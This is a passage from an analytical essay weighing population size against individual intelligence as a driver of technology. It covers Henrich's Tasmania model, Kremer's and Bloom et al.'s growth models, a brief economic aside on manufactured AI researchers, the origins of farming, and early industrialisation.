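If α/β is 7, N* is e^6.423, or about 616, so a master needs about 616 pupils before she can expect the best of them to equal her. If α/β is 6, N* is e^5.423, or about 227.

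| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A community of 400 learners would therefore gradually lose a skill with an α/β ratio of 7. It could keep the skill by growing past 616 learners or by learning a little better. Because the model uses the logarithm of population, a modest improvement in learning has the same effect as a large increase in the number of learners. Cutting α by one-seventh, with β unchanged, helps as much as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7.

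Individual intelligence could be included in this model, since quick learners presumably lose less when they copy, but Henrich deliberately assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities. His model shows that population size alone could produce large differences in technology between equally intelligent populations. It does not show that intelligence matters little, and its arithmetic suggests that a species of slightly better learners could keep the same skills with far fewer members.

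For very simple skills, α can be negative, because most people can improve on what their teacher showed them. Then a population of any size makes progress. Henrich thinks this is rare, since people will have found the obvious improvements within a few generations, leaving only the hard ones.

The equation also implies that, as long as N, α and β stay the same, skill rises or falls by the same amount in every generation, forever. Henrich supposes that a population losing skill falls back on simpler tools, which are easier to copy, so the decline eventually stops. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) objects that the model works as claimed only if one assumes implausibly high levels of skill.

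### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, sewn bark canoes and a variety of nets.

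The Tasmanians stopped using some things their ancestors had used. Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania that are at least 18,000 years old. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but by 4,000 years ago there was only one for every fifteen. Bone tools disappeared altogether about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappeared at around the same time. Stone tools, however, became slightly finer.

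The model can account for this mixture. Henrich illustrates this with a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000. Skills improve only if their α/β ratio is below a threshold, which drops from about 8.9 to about 7.5. Skills between those values start to decay, while easier ones keep improving, but more slowly. The model most directly challenges the idea that intelligent individuals are enough by implying that even a gifted Tasmanian who reinvented the fishing net would make no lasting difference. The net would get a little worse with each generation of pupils until it disappeared again.

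Henrich argues that the missing tools would have been useful in Tasmania. He compares the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who also lived on seals, shellfish and birds in a cold, windy climate. The Ona and Yahgan made bows, fishing nets, barbed spears, bone awls and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. Henrich also mentions the Tiwi, about 5,500 people who lived on two tropical islands and had little contact with Australia. Their food-getting tools were as simple as the Tasmanians'.

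Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the whole account. They write that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming.

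The evidence that the Tasmanians once fished is also in doubt. One archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replies that the Tasmanians' failure to develop fishing would then be just as puzzling as its loss. But such a failure would weaken his case, because a shrinking population explains the loss of a skill much more directly than it explains the failure to invent one.

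Tasmania seems to me weak evidence for the model, even if the missing tools are striking. Bone tools outlasted the land bridge by roughly 6,500 years, or more than 200 generations, so the loss per generation must have been tiny. Nobody has measured α or β for bone points. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment, but without such estimates, the main evidence that a skill was hard to learn is that it disappeared. When he and eight co-authors replied to the critics later in 2016, they left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on the Tasmanian case.

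### Counting tools on islands and continents

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, 2010) compares the fishing tools of ten Pacific island populations around the time of early European contact, so it doesn't depend on one island's history. Kline and Boyd chose islands because groups on a continent also learn from their neighbours, so the size of one group is a poor measure of how many people share its knowledge.

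"Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania" counted the kinds of tools each society had and the working parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley gives two examples. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Malekula, with around 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tools, so even if population is the cause, the number of kinds grows much more slowly than the population.

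The archaeologist Mark Collard has tested a rival explanation based on environmental risk, which holds that people make more elaborate, specialised tools when a failed hunt is more likely to mean starvation. His team found that the number of tools used by hunter-gatherers in western North America varied with rainfall in the driest month, a rough measure of that risk, but they detected no effect of population size.

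In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard's team found the opposite among 40 groups of farmers and herders. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many food-getting tools a group had and 39% in the tools' total number of parts, while risk explained no additional variation.

Vaesen and colleagues, who include Collard, found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Only two supported an effect of population size, the one on Pacific islands and one on food producers. They add that even these two results may reflect specialisation instead. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, and someone who only builds boats gets more practice at it, so specialisation could produce better tools without Henrich's mechanism.

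In their 2016 reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues object that most of the negative studies counted the wrong people. The model's N is the number of people who share information, and hunter-gatherers often learn from members of other groups, so a band of 200 with many visitors may belong to an information-sharing network of thousands. Derex and Mesoudi, who co-wrote that reply, agree in their 2020 review, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*. They also report the complaint that several of the negative studies reuse the same data and shouldn't count separately.

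The objection about contact is fair, but it also applies to the favourable results, since the 40 groups of farmers and herders had neighbours too. If a census is too crude to count against the theory among hunter-gatherers, the results among farmers can't be strong support for it. The study of Pacific islands is better evidence, because open water limits contact and Kline and Boyd recorded at least roughly how much contact each group had. But it covers only ten populations, one of them far larger than the rest. Larger islands may also have more kinds of coast to fish, which could itself lead to more kinds of fishing tools.

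### Who learns from whom

The two sides also disagree about the model's assumption that everyone copies the best person. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size had no link to skill when people learned only from their parents or copied whatever was most common.

Henrich had already considered a mixture. If people copy the most skilled person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

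Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

Change is slower, but the critical population is the same unless p is exactly zero. Henrich and colleagues add that in the studies their critics cite, people first learn from their parents and later switch to someone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters and respected shamans.

The defenders have the better argument here, with one qualification. The revised equation assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as the master's pupils do, a master still needs 616 pupils, and a population in which only half the learners copy her may need up to about 1,230 learners. Population size still matters in that case, but the threshold is higher.

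Vaesen and colleagues are more convincing when they ask what people do after their skills decline. A village that catches 100 fish a day with nets might lose some members to disease and then catch only 90. The villagers could switch to lines, as Henrich's account of decline suggests. They could also keep their nets, since they have fewer people to feed, or practise more, store food or trade. The formula describes how well people copy, and using it to predict which tools archaeologists will find requires further assumptions about what people choose to do.

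Complexity is also hard to measure. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) notes that modellers have used the word to mean at least three things: how useful a technique is, how inaccurately people copy it, and how many parts it has. A fishing line with one badly tied knot has as many parts as a good one, so counting parts can miss the kind of decline that Henrich's model describes.

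### Larger groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the size of a group and control who sees what. In 2013, Maxime Derex and his colleagues recruited 366 male students for a computer game. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that the students played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and that each watched a video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net and then tried to draw one, 15 times in all. According to Derex and Mesoudi, tools in larger groups were less likely to deteriorate and more likely to improve, and larger groups were more likely to keep both kinds of tool in use.

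*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna et al., 2014) reports experiments with chains of ten generations of participants. Newcomers learned to edit an image or tie knots after seeing the work of either one person or five people from the previous generation. Those who could learn from five did better at editing and lost less of the knot-tying skill. Henrich, a co-author, told Nature that for producing complex tools "it's better to be social than smart" (excerpted by History News Network). The experiments cannot support that comparison, because they varied how many people each participant could learn from but not how smart the participants were.

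Andersson and Read (2014) dispute the results in *Group size and cultural complexity*. They reanalysed the data from Derex's game and concluded that larger groups did worse. The result apparently depends on how groups are scored.

A later experiment, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), had people make paper aeroplanes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved only when they saw the work of one. Those who saw more had access to better planes but seemed to have trouble keeping track of them all. Derex and Mesoudi object that participants had to spend 90 seconds on each person's work, in random order, whereas learners in Henrich's model choose the best person to copy. The objection is reasonable, but it also implies that a larger group helps only when people can tell whom to copy and have time to do it.

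Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments that support an effect of group size and two that don't. They admit most of the designs differ from Henrich's model in important ways. Many let participants combine ideas from several people, which the model leaves out, and in some a skill could hardly be lost.

Combining existing tools may well be the more important effect. In the computer model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), the number of tools a population can sustain grows with the square of its size for some kinds of invention, and with the fourth power for inventions that combine existing tools. If two isolated populations of equal size merged, they would eventually have twice as many tools of the first kind as they had in total before, and eight times as many of the second. The exponents depend on the rules chosen for the model, and the ten Pacific populations do not show such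 a steep increase. Too much contact can also be a disadvantage, because people who all learn the same things have less to combine.

### More people, more ideas

In Henrich's model, a larger population protects skills from bad copying. The economist Michael Kremer gave numbers a simpler role in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), in which more people have more ideas. Once someone has invented the plough, everyone can use the idea, and a million users cost the inventor no more thought than ten. So if each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, technology grows faster in a larger population:

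growth rate of technology = g × population,

where g stands for the ideas each person contributes.

Kremer added Thomas Malthus's assumption that for most of history better technology led to more people instead of richer people. When harvests improved, the population grew until income per person fell back to its earlier level. More people produce better technology, which supports more people, so the growth rate of population should rise in proportion to population. Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years and found that it fits fairly well until the 20th century, when people in rich countries began having fewer children.

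In this model, doubling g, the average person's inventiveness, has the same effect on the growth of technology as doubling the population. The same history is therefore consistent with many ordinary minds or with fewer, more inventive ones. To treat Kremer's long record as evidence that population size mattered, we have to assume that the average person's inventiveness stayed about the same.

Kremer based a separate test on the rising seas that isolated Tasmania. They also cut off the Americas and Australia from the connected landmass of Africa, Asia and Europe. If all these regions had similar technology and population density at the time, the largest would have had the most people, and so the most ideas, and its technology should have advanced fastest.

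By 1500, shortly after Columbus reached the Americas, technology had advanced further in the larger regions, as measured by population density. Kremer used this measure because better technology supports more people on the same land. Africa, Asia and Europe together had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. Estimates for Tasmania range from about 0.02 to 0.07, so they don't establish that its density was lower than Australia's.

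The ordering matches the model's prediction, but three regions would line up by size one time in six by chance. Larger landmasses also have more kinds of climate and more wild plants and animals that people might domesticate. A region's size could therefore have affected its technology through crops and livestock, such as wheat and cattle, as much as through its number of thinkers.

### When ideas get harder to find

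Kremer's simplest equation assumes that having ideas is equally hard at every level of technology. Economists now use a more flexible version:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ.

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by how much output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. dA/dt is how fast that stock grows, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, as microscopes did for biology, and negative if people find the easy ideas first.

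In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated how steeply the difficulty of finding new ideas rises. They divided the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers, measured as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. In the United States, research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth had not increased. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41, halving roughly every 13 years. It had also declined in agriculture and medicine. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

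For the whole economy, with λ set to 1, they estimate that 1 − φ is about 3.1, so each 1% rise in technology makes research about 3.1% less productive.

Now suppose that every researcher suddenly becomes twice as productive, perhaps because of greater intelligence, so that δ doubles once and stays there. If the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, technology was growing by about 5 ÷ 3.1, or 1.6% a year. It then goes through three stages:

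1. Growth jumps to 3.2% a year.
2. Technology rises above its old path, which makes new ideas harder to find, so growth slows.
3. When technology is about 25% above the old path, research has become exactly twice as hard, since 1.25^3.1 is about 2. This cancels the doubling of δ, and growth is back to 1.6%.

The level of technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^(1/3.1), or about 1.25. Around half of the increase arrives within 11 years. The long-run growth rate is λ times the growth rate of L, divided by 1 − φ, and does not depend on δ.

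The answer depends heavily on 1 − φ. Bloom and his co-authors estimate it at only about 0.2 for computer chips, because chips have improved so much that research got only a little harder with each step.

| How fast ideas get harder (1 − φ) | Eventual effect of doubling δ once |
|---|---|
| 0 | growth rate doubles permanently |
| 0.2 (computer chips) | technology 32 times higher |
| 1 | technology 2 times higher |
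| 3.1 (whole US economy) | technology 1.25 times higher |

The calculation behind these figures treats technology as a single number and assumes that the same pattern will continue and that research productivity has declined only because ideas have become harder to find. Some of the decline could instead come from more paperwork, worse choices of project, or less able people entering research as the profession grew. In that case δ has been falling, ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as the calculation assumes, and doubling δ would be worth more than 25%.

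Doubling intelligence would also not necessarily double δ, because a chemist who thinks twice as fast still waits just as long for her reaction to finish. But δ might keep rising instead of doubling once. If it rose by 1% every year, long-run growth would increase by about a third of a percentage point.

### If people could build researchers

The result about long-run growth also depends on the assumption that technology does not affect the number of researchers. In Kremer's account, this was false for most of history because better technology fed more people. That feedback ended when richer parents chose to have smaller families. It could resume if people could manufacture researchers, as some expect to do with AI systems, because the income from new ideas could pay for more researchers.

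Whether growth then speeds up depends on how much extra workers raise output, both directly and by improving technology. In a simple version of the model, a fixed share of output goes into building workers who can do research or anything else. Adding 1% more of them directly raises output by θ%, where θ is less than 1 because they all share the same land, energy and materials. Bloom and his co-authors' estimate implies that they also eventually raise technology, and with it output, by another 0.32% (1 ÷ 3.1). If the two effects add up to more than 1%, which happens when θ is above about 0.68, output grows faster than the workforce. The same share of output can then expand the workforce even faster, so growth keeps accelerating.

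So growth could accelerate even with the steep decline in research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors found. A one-time doubling of δ would also yield a gain of more than 25% in such an economy, because the extra output would build more researchers. But θ could easily be lower than 0.68 if manufactured researchers spend much of their time waiting for scarce materials, permits or slow experiments. Its value in such an economy cannot be inferred from any human population.

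## The archaeological record and the origins of farming

Fossil skulls and stone tools provide a rough check on Kremer's assumption, in his million-year comparison, that the average person stayed about equally inventive. They also show that *Homo sapiens* had brains as large as ours for nearly 290,000 years before anyone lived by farming.

| Years ago | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million | Stone tools that took 1 to 6 steps to make |
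| 1.8 million to 600,000 | Stone tools that took 4 to 7 steps |
| Since 600,000 | Stone tools that took 5 to 18 steps |
| 300,000 | Skulls that held brains of present-day size |
| 35,000 | Skulls with the rounded shape of present-day ones |
| 11,500 | First farmers |

### Tools and skulls

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compared the number of steps in ancient toolmaking with the number toolmakers can manage without inherited knowledge. They estimated this baseline from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, and from experiments in which beginners chipped stone or the flaking was random (Arizona State University, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). Toolmaking went well beyond this baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. That is roughly twice the age of our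 species, so cumulative culture seems to have begun among earlier humans.

A longer procedure is not necessarily harder to think through. In the Levallois technique, a toolmaker chips a lump of stone into shape, then detaches a finished flake with one last blow. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* takes this as a sign of highly complex and flexible planning. But Sterelny and Hiscock (2025), in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, point out that methods like this were in one way easier than making the older hand axes, because a toolmaker could correct a mistake by reshaping the stone, whereas every strike on a hand axe mattered.

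Brains rot, so researchers scan the inside of fossil skulls instead. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz did this with 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils for *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018). The oldest, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, held brains of about 1,400 millilitres, well within today's range, but their braincases were long and low. According to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently*, only the fossils younger than 35,000 years have the round shape of living people's skulls. The rounding comes mainly from bulges over two parts of the brain that help with tool use and working memory, among many other things.

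### Why farming came so late

Our species existed for nearly 290,000 years before it began farming, and Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours, never farmed. This suggests that large brains were not enough to produce farming. They may still have been necessary, but people had them both before and after farming began, so they cannot explain why it began when it did.

One reply is that brains changed late in some way other than size. Hublin notes that the change towards a rounder shape seems to parallel the gradual appearance of modern behaviour in the archaeological record. Gunz, Tilot and colleagues (2019), in *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity*, found that some living people carry Neanderthal DNA that is associated with slightly less rounded skulls and affects genes involved in making and insulating nerve cells. A rounder skull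 may therefore reflect a change in how the brain develops.

The fossil evidence for the date of this change is weak, however. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) reports that the sample included four skulls from 120,000 to 115,000 years ago and then none until 36,000 years ago. One of the researchers also warns, in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, that casts of the braincase are "mute about internal brain organization." Even if the change was complete only 35,000 years ago, it came more than 23,000 years before farming. People in Asia and the Americas began farming independently, so a genetic change that triggered it must either have happened before their ancestors separated or have happened more than once.

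A second reply is that populations were too small and scattered to hold on to difficult skills, as in Henrich's model. The African record fits this explanation. Sterelny and Hiscock describe innovations that appeared in one region, lasted a few thousand years and vanished. From about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, people at one site in southern Africa heated stone to make it easier to work and made flasks from ostrich eggs. Later remains there look much like those of other sites in the region. Sterelny and Hiscock conclude that the way people lived depended less and less on the inborn abilities of individuals. It is hard to see how changes in the brain could explain the loss of skills, since brains did not change back. But the losses alone aren't proof that populations were too small, because people may also have moved away or stopped needing what they had made.

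The third reply is that the evidence has rotted. Rope, hide and most wood decay, unlike stone, so people may have been inventive in ways nobody can now see. In 2017 *Complexity and technological evolution* concluded that no existing dataset was good enough to test whether technology had become more complex over time. The reply is more convincing for tools than for farming, which leaves behind villages and charred grain. Geneticists can also use the DNA of living crops to estimate when those crops split from their wild relatives. But a crop that people gave up would have no living descendants, so a brief early attempt at farming could have escaped notice.

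### Climate

People invented farming at least seven times between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago: in the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, north China, south China, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America. These populations had no known contact. Because people had lived without farming for so long before then, the fairly close timing suggests a common outside cause, most obviously the end of the last ice age.

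Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that nobody could have farmed during the ice age. Much of the world was very dry. Plants grow less when they have less carbon dioxide, and the air held about 190 parts per million of it, compared with 250 at the start of the present warm period. The climate was also erratic. Off the coast of California, the water temperature swung by about 8°C over centuries and millennia, compared with about 2°C since. Droughts and floods as severe as those we now see once a century might have come once a decade.

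Foragers could cope with a changing climate by switching to whatever plants did well that year. Farmers commit to a few crops, and stored grain gets them through a bad season but hardly through several bad years in a row. People also need a long time to learn to live mainly on plants, which are often toxic and generally low in protein. By the time a community had worked out a good diet and rearranged its year around the harvest, the climate would have changed again.

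The Natufians of the Middle East provide a partial test. In a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, they settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When cold, unstable conditions returned for about a thousand years, they went back to moving around. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, so something else about the climate must have caused this. Their successors began to domesticate the same plants once stable warmth returned, around 11,600 years ago. Some archaeologists think instead that the cold spell forced the Natufians to start planting. Richerson and colleagues reply that about 15 similar cold spells earlier in the ice age had not led to farming anywhere.

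Richerson and colleagues' theory doesn't explain the previous warm period as well. That period began about 130,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed and carbon dioxide was plentiful. They suggest that the climate was less stable then than it is now, but admit that the records conflict and that some show about 10,000 years of stability. They also think people then were very likely "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing agriculture. So climate can explain why nobody farmed 30,000 years ago, but the absence of farming 120,000 years ago may only make sense if people's minds or knowledge changed later.

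Whether farming was impossible also depends on how fast people innovate. In this theory, farming failed to develop because the climate changed faster than people could adapt their way of life. A population that learned and invented much faster might have kept up. The theory explains the timing of farming without assuming any difference in intelligence, but it is compatible with large marginal returns to intelligence.

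### Seasons and storage

The economist Andrea Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), objects that people near the Equator had lived in similar warmth for tens of thousands of years without farming. He thinks the trigger was a bigger difference between the seasons. Slow changes in the Earth's tilt and orbit meant that by 12,000 years ago, the gap between summer and winter sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere was the largest it had been in 50,000 years. Foragers with too much food in one season and too little in another had good reason to store it, and stored food keeps people in one place. Once settled, they could much more easily try planting.

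Matranga's model has a band of foragers with access to a hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley provides nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December, where γ is the extra food people get by moving. Nomads use each place in its better month. Settlers stay on the hill, store the July surplus and eat 1 unit in each month. Because a hungry month does more harm than an equally large feast does good, the model adds the logarithms of the two months' food. Settling is then better when

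(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1.

If γ is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, nomads eat 1.5 units in July and 0.7 in December. The product is 1.05, so they keep moving. If σ rises to 0.7, they eat 1.7 and 0.5, the product falls to 0.85, and they do better to settle, even though they then eat 2 units in total instead of 2.2. The model therefore explains why people might choose a way of life that gave them less food.

Across the world, places where the gap between summer and winter temperatures was 8°C larger adopted farming about 1,000 years earlier. Matranga also tested four predictions on each of the seven independent inventions of farming, and confirmed 22 of the 28 results. One prediction was that people settled before they farmed. Only half of the predictions held in Mexico and in eastern North America, and in Mexico people took up some kinds of farming before they settled, contrary to the model. Gaps in the record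 might explain some of these failures, but with only seven cases, each one matters. The orbital cycles also repeat, so people must have lived through strongly seasonal periods more than 50,000 years ago, yet they did not farm then.

### Population and property

Richerson and colleagues argue that populations grow too fast for population pressure to explain when farming began. In that older explanation, the world slowly filled up until foraging could no longer feed everyone. But a population growing by only 0.1% a year increases tenfold in about 2,300 years, so people would have filled the available land many times over in the roughly 30,000 years before farming. Food shortages must have been a regular part of life long before then.

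Population growth does explain well how farming spread. Farmers get more food from each square kilometre than foragers do, so they become more numerous and can push foragers off the land or persuade them to take up farming. This process, which Richerson and colleagues call a competitive ratchet, can spread farming even if the average farmer lives no better than the average forager. It can also be slow. Foragers kept their way of life in most of western North America and Australia until Europeans arrived.

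The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi connect farming with property rights, which Matranga mentions as a factor that may have acted alongside the warmer climate. Farmers work for months before the harvest, and have little reason to do so if their neighbours can take the crop. But ownership rules are of little use when food is wild and scattered, because nobody can guard it. So farming and property each make the other worthwhile, and neither is easy to start alone. If this is right, a brilliant forager who worked out how to grow barley might have gained nothing, because she could not change her neighbours' customs by herself. The idea is hard to test because archaeologists cannot dig up the rules about who could open a granary.

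These explanations can be combined. A stable climate made farming possible, marked seasons gave people a reason to settle and store food, property rights protected the harvest, and competition between groups spread farming. None of these explanations requires the first farmers to have been more intelligent than the foragers they descended from.

### Smaller bodies, steadier meals

Early farming probably did not feed people better than foraging. Matranga cites skeletons showing that the first farmers were shorter than foragers and had more joint disease, which suggests that they ate less and worked harder. Their bones lack the lines that severe childhood hunger can leave, so their meals may have been more regular, even if smaller. Height is an imperfect measure of food because infections, which spread easily in crowded villages, also stunt children. The tools show no sign of a sudden leap.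 At Jarmo, a farming village in the Middle East about 9,000 years ago, people processed grain in much the same way as foragers had 2,000 years earlier.

Yudkowsky counts cultivated wheat among the achievements of intelligence. But if the first farmers were worse fed than their ancestors, they can hardly have chosen farming for the sake of cities that came thousands of years later. Roots of Progress presents farming as a major leap in people's control over their lives, but says that circumstances probably led or forced them into it. The first effect of farming was to increase the amount of food each piece of land produced, and therefore the number of people.

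### How wheat changed without a plan

When wild wheat ripens, its ears break apart and scatter their seeds. A few plants have a mutation that keeps the seeds on the stalk. This is a disadvantage in the wild, but a person harvesting with a sickle loses much of the loose grain and brings home nearly all of the grain that stays attached. If she sows some of her harvest on new ground, plants with the mutation will be more common in the next crop.

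If one plant in 1,000 has the mutation and harvesters bring home twice as large a share of its grain, the ratio of mutant to ordinary plants doubles with every sowing, and after ten sowings the two kinds are about equally common. The real change took far longer, partly because people also gathered wild grain and often cut the ears before they were ripe. Sowing also favours seeds that sprout promptly, since a seed that lies dormant misses the harvest. People could cause these changes without understanding heredity or even wanting better wheat. Richerson and colleagues describe such changes as a coevolution of people's habits with their plants and animals.

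Farming did take some deliberate thought, though. Someone had to save seed for spring when the family was hungry in winter, and decide where to sow it. Farmers also scattered their fields so that one flood or hailstorm would not destroy everything. Adding beans or lentils to a diet of cereals made up for some of the missing meat, although people could have learned that by trial and error. Foresight helped to start the process, but the farmers were planning for next year's harvest, and they changed the plant as a side effect of harvesting it.

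### Starving explorers and poisonous roots

The Americans' misfortune in Panama is one of Henrich's examples of how much people depend on inherited knowledge. Another is Sir John Franklin's search for the Northwest Passage, which Holmes (2016) retells in *The Secret of Our Success*. Franklin set out in 1845 with two well-equipped ships and a crew of mostly young, healthy men. Ice trapped them near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and Franklin and all 128 of his crew died. The Inuit had lived comfortably in the area for generations and called a nearby bay "lots of fat". In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich tells Patel about European explorers who got into trouble in the Australian desert while their camels escaped and thrived. The camels could smell distant water and digest plants that would have poisoned the men.

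In *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (2023), the philosopher Kim Sterelny draws a different lesson from such disasters. He says that an observant person could discover almost any single fact that local foragers know, but nobody could discover all of them alone, since foragers may recognise hundreds or even thousands of plants. On this view, the explorers mainly ran out of time. He adds that the first people to reach Australia and New Guinea, then one landmass, occupied most or all of it within a few thousand years, even though it was very unlike the islands they came from. A few thousand years is a long time for a stranded crew but a very short time for genetic evolution.

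The sailors and the Inuit also had the same kind of brain, so comparing them can't show what a crew of much more intelligent beings would have managed in the same three years.

Henrich's food examples are harder to reconcile with the view that people reason their way to useful techniques. Manioc, or cassava, is a root with enough cyanide to poison people. In the Amazon, people scrape, grate, soak and boil it, then leave it for two days. Some of these steps are easy to discover, because rinsing makes the root less bitter. But the remaining cyanide does its damage slowly, so a cook who skipped the later steps would notice nothing for a long time. Henrich suggests that families who processed their manioc more thoroughly were healthier and that their neighbours copied them. When the plant reached Africa without the full procedure, people ate it badly processed and fell ill. In Fiji, pregnant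 and breastfeeding women avoid certain reef fish because of a taboo that none of them could explain to Henrich. He and his wife found that the taboo covers the species most likely to carry a dangerous toxin.

Sterelny accepts that people use some recipes without understanding why they work. His example is the ash that many Central American communities add to maize, which prevents a vitamin deficiency. But he thinks such recipes are only a small part of what foragers know. A tracker must interpret combinations of footprints she has never seen before. Someone who manages land with fire has to judge the wind, the slope and the dryness of the grass. Nobody can do either by following fixed steps, so foragers need good judgement to use the knowledge they have inherited.

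Women in Fiji may not know why a taboo exists, but their ignorance is weak evidence that the people who started it didn't know either. Someone may have seen women fall ill after eating a certain fish and warned her daughters, and later generations may have kept the warning but forgotten the reason. Or the rule may have spread without anyone connecting the fish to the illness, as Henrich supposes. Both histories would leave the same taboo, and nobody recorded which one happened.

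### Have people's minds changed since farming began?

Henrich told Patel that human brains have been shrinking for 10,000 years and that "we've actually been getting dumber". He suggested that each person needs less brainpower in large societies with specialised jobs, and compared this with ants, whose brains shrink when their colonies divide work. If he is right, material progress sped up while individual intelligence fell.

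Researchers dispute whether and when brains shrank, because the answer depends on which skulls they include and how they group them by date and region. Early farmers were also shorter than foragers, and smaller bodies tend to have smaller brains, so some shrinkage would not be surprising and need not have affected reasoning. Henrich puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at only 0.24. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, a fairly large drop in brain size of one standard deviation would lower IQ by less than 4 points. The claim that people became "dumber" therefore goes well beyond the skull evidence, and it fits poorly with Henrich's own doubts about what IQ measures.

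Ancient DNA seems to support the opposite view. Patel raised a finding from the geneticist David Reich's laboratory of signs of selection in Europe over the last 10,000 years for genetic variants associated with more education today. Researchers combine many such variants, each with a tiny effect, into a polygenic score. DNA from old bones can show that the variants spread faster than chance and migration would explain.

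Genetic scores from ancient DNA can't show that people became better at reasoning. Henrich objected that nobody went to school 8,000 years ago, and that perseverance and the ability to sit still also help people do well at school. A variant that helps a child in a modern classroom might have spread among ancient farmers for an unrelated reason, such as resistance to disease. Scores based on IQ tests instead of schooling measure reasoning more directly, but they are still based on the variants' effects in people alive today. Because these effects are so small, slight errors in separating them from differences in ancestry can add up to a false trend.

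Even if selection improved reasoning in Europe, most of it would have happened after farming began in the Middle East, so it cannot have started farming there. It also could not explain why people in Mexico, the Andes and China, whose ancestors were not in the sample, took up farming.

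## Historical studies of industry, infrastructure and information networks

English income per person hardly grew between 1300 and 1700, even though the printing press and Newton's laws of motion appeared in that period. Over the past 200 years, British income has grown by about 1.5% a year, enough to double roughly every 47 years. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a guide to that year's economics award, gives these figures and traces the change to the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain and then spread.

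Superior British intelligence probably doesn't explain the Industrial Revolution. Growth sped up within a few generations, which is very little time for brains to change, and France had the better theorists. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, write that a French textbook of 1790 had a better chapter on steam engines than anything then available in English. Around 1750 Jacques de Vaucanson invented a lathe with a sliding tool-holder, forty years before Henry Maudslay did in England, but nobody in France developed it further. This evidence shows that France had plenty of clever inventors, but it can't prove that the British and French populations were equally able, because nobody tested their reasoning at the time.

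### Knowing why as well as how

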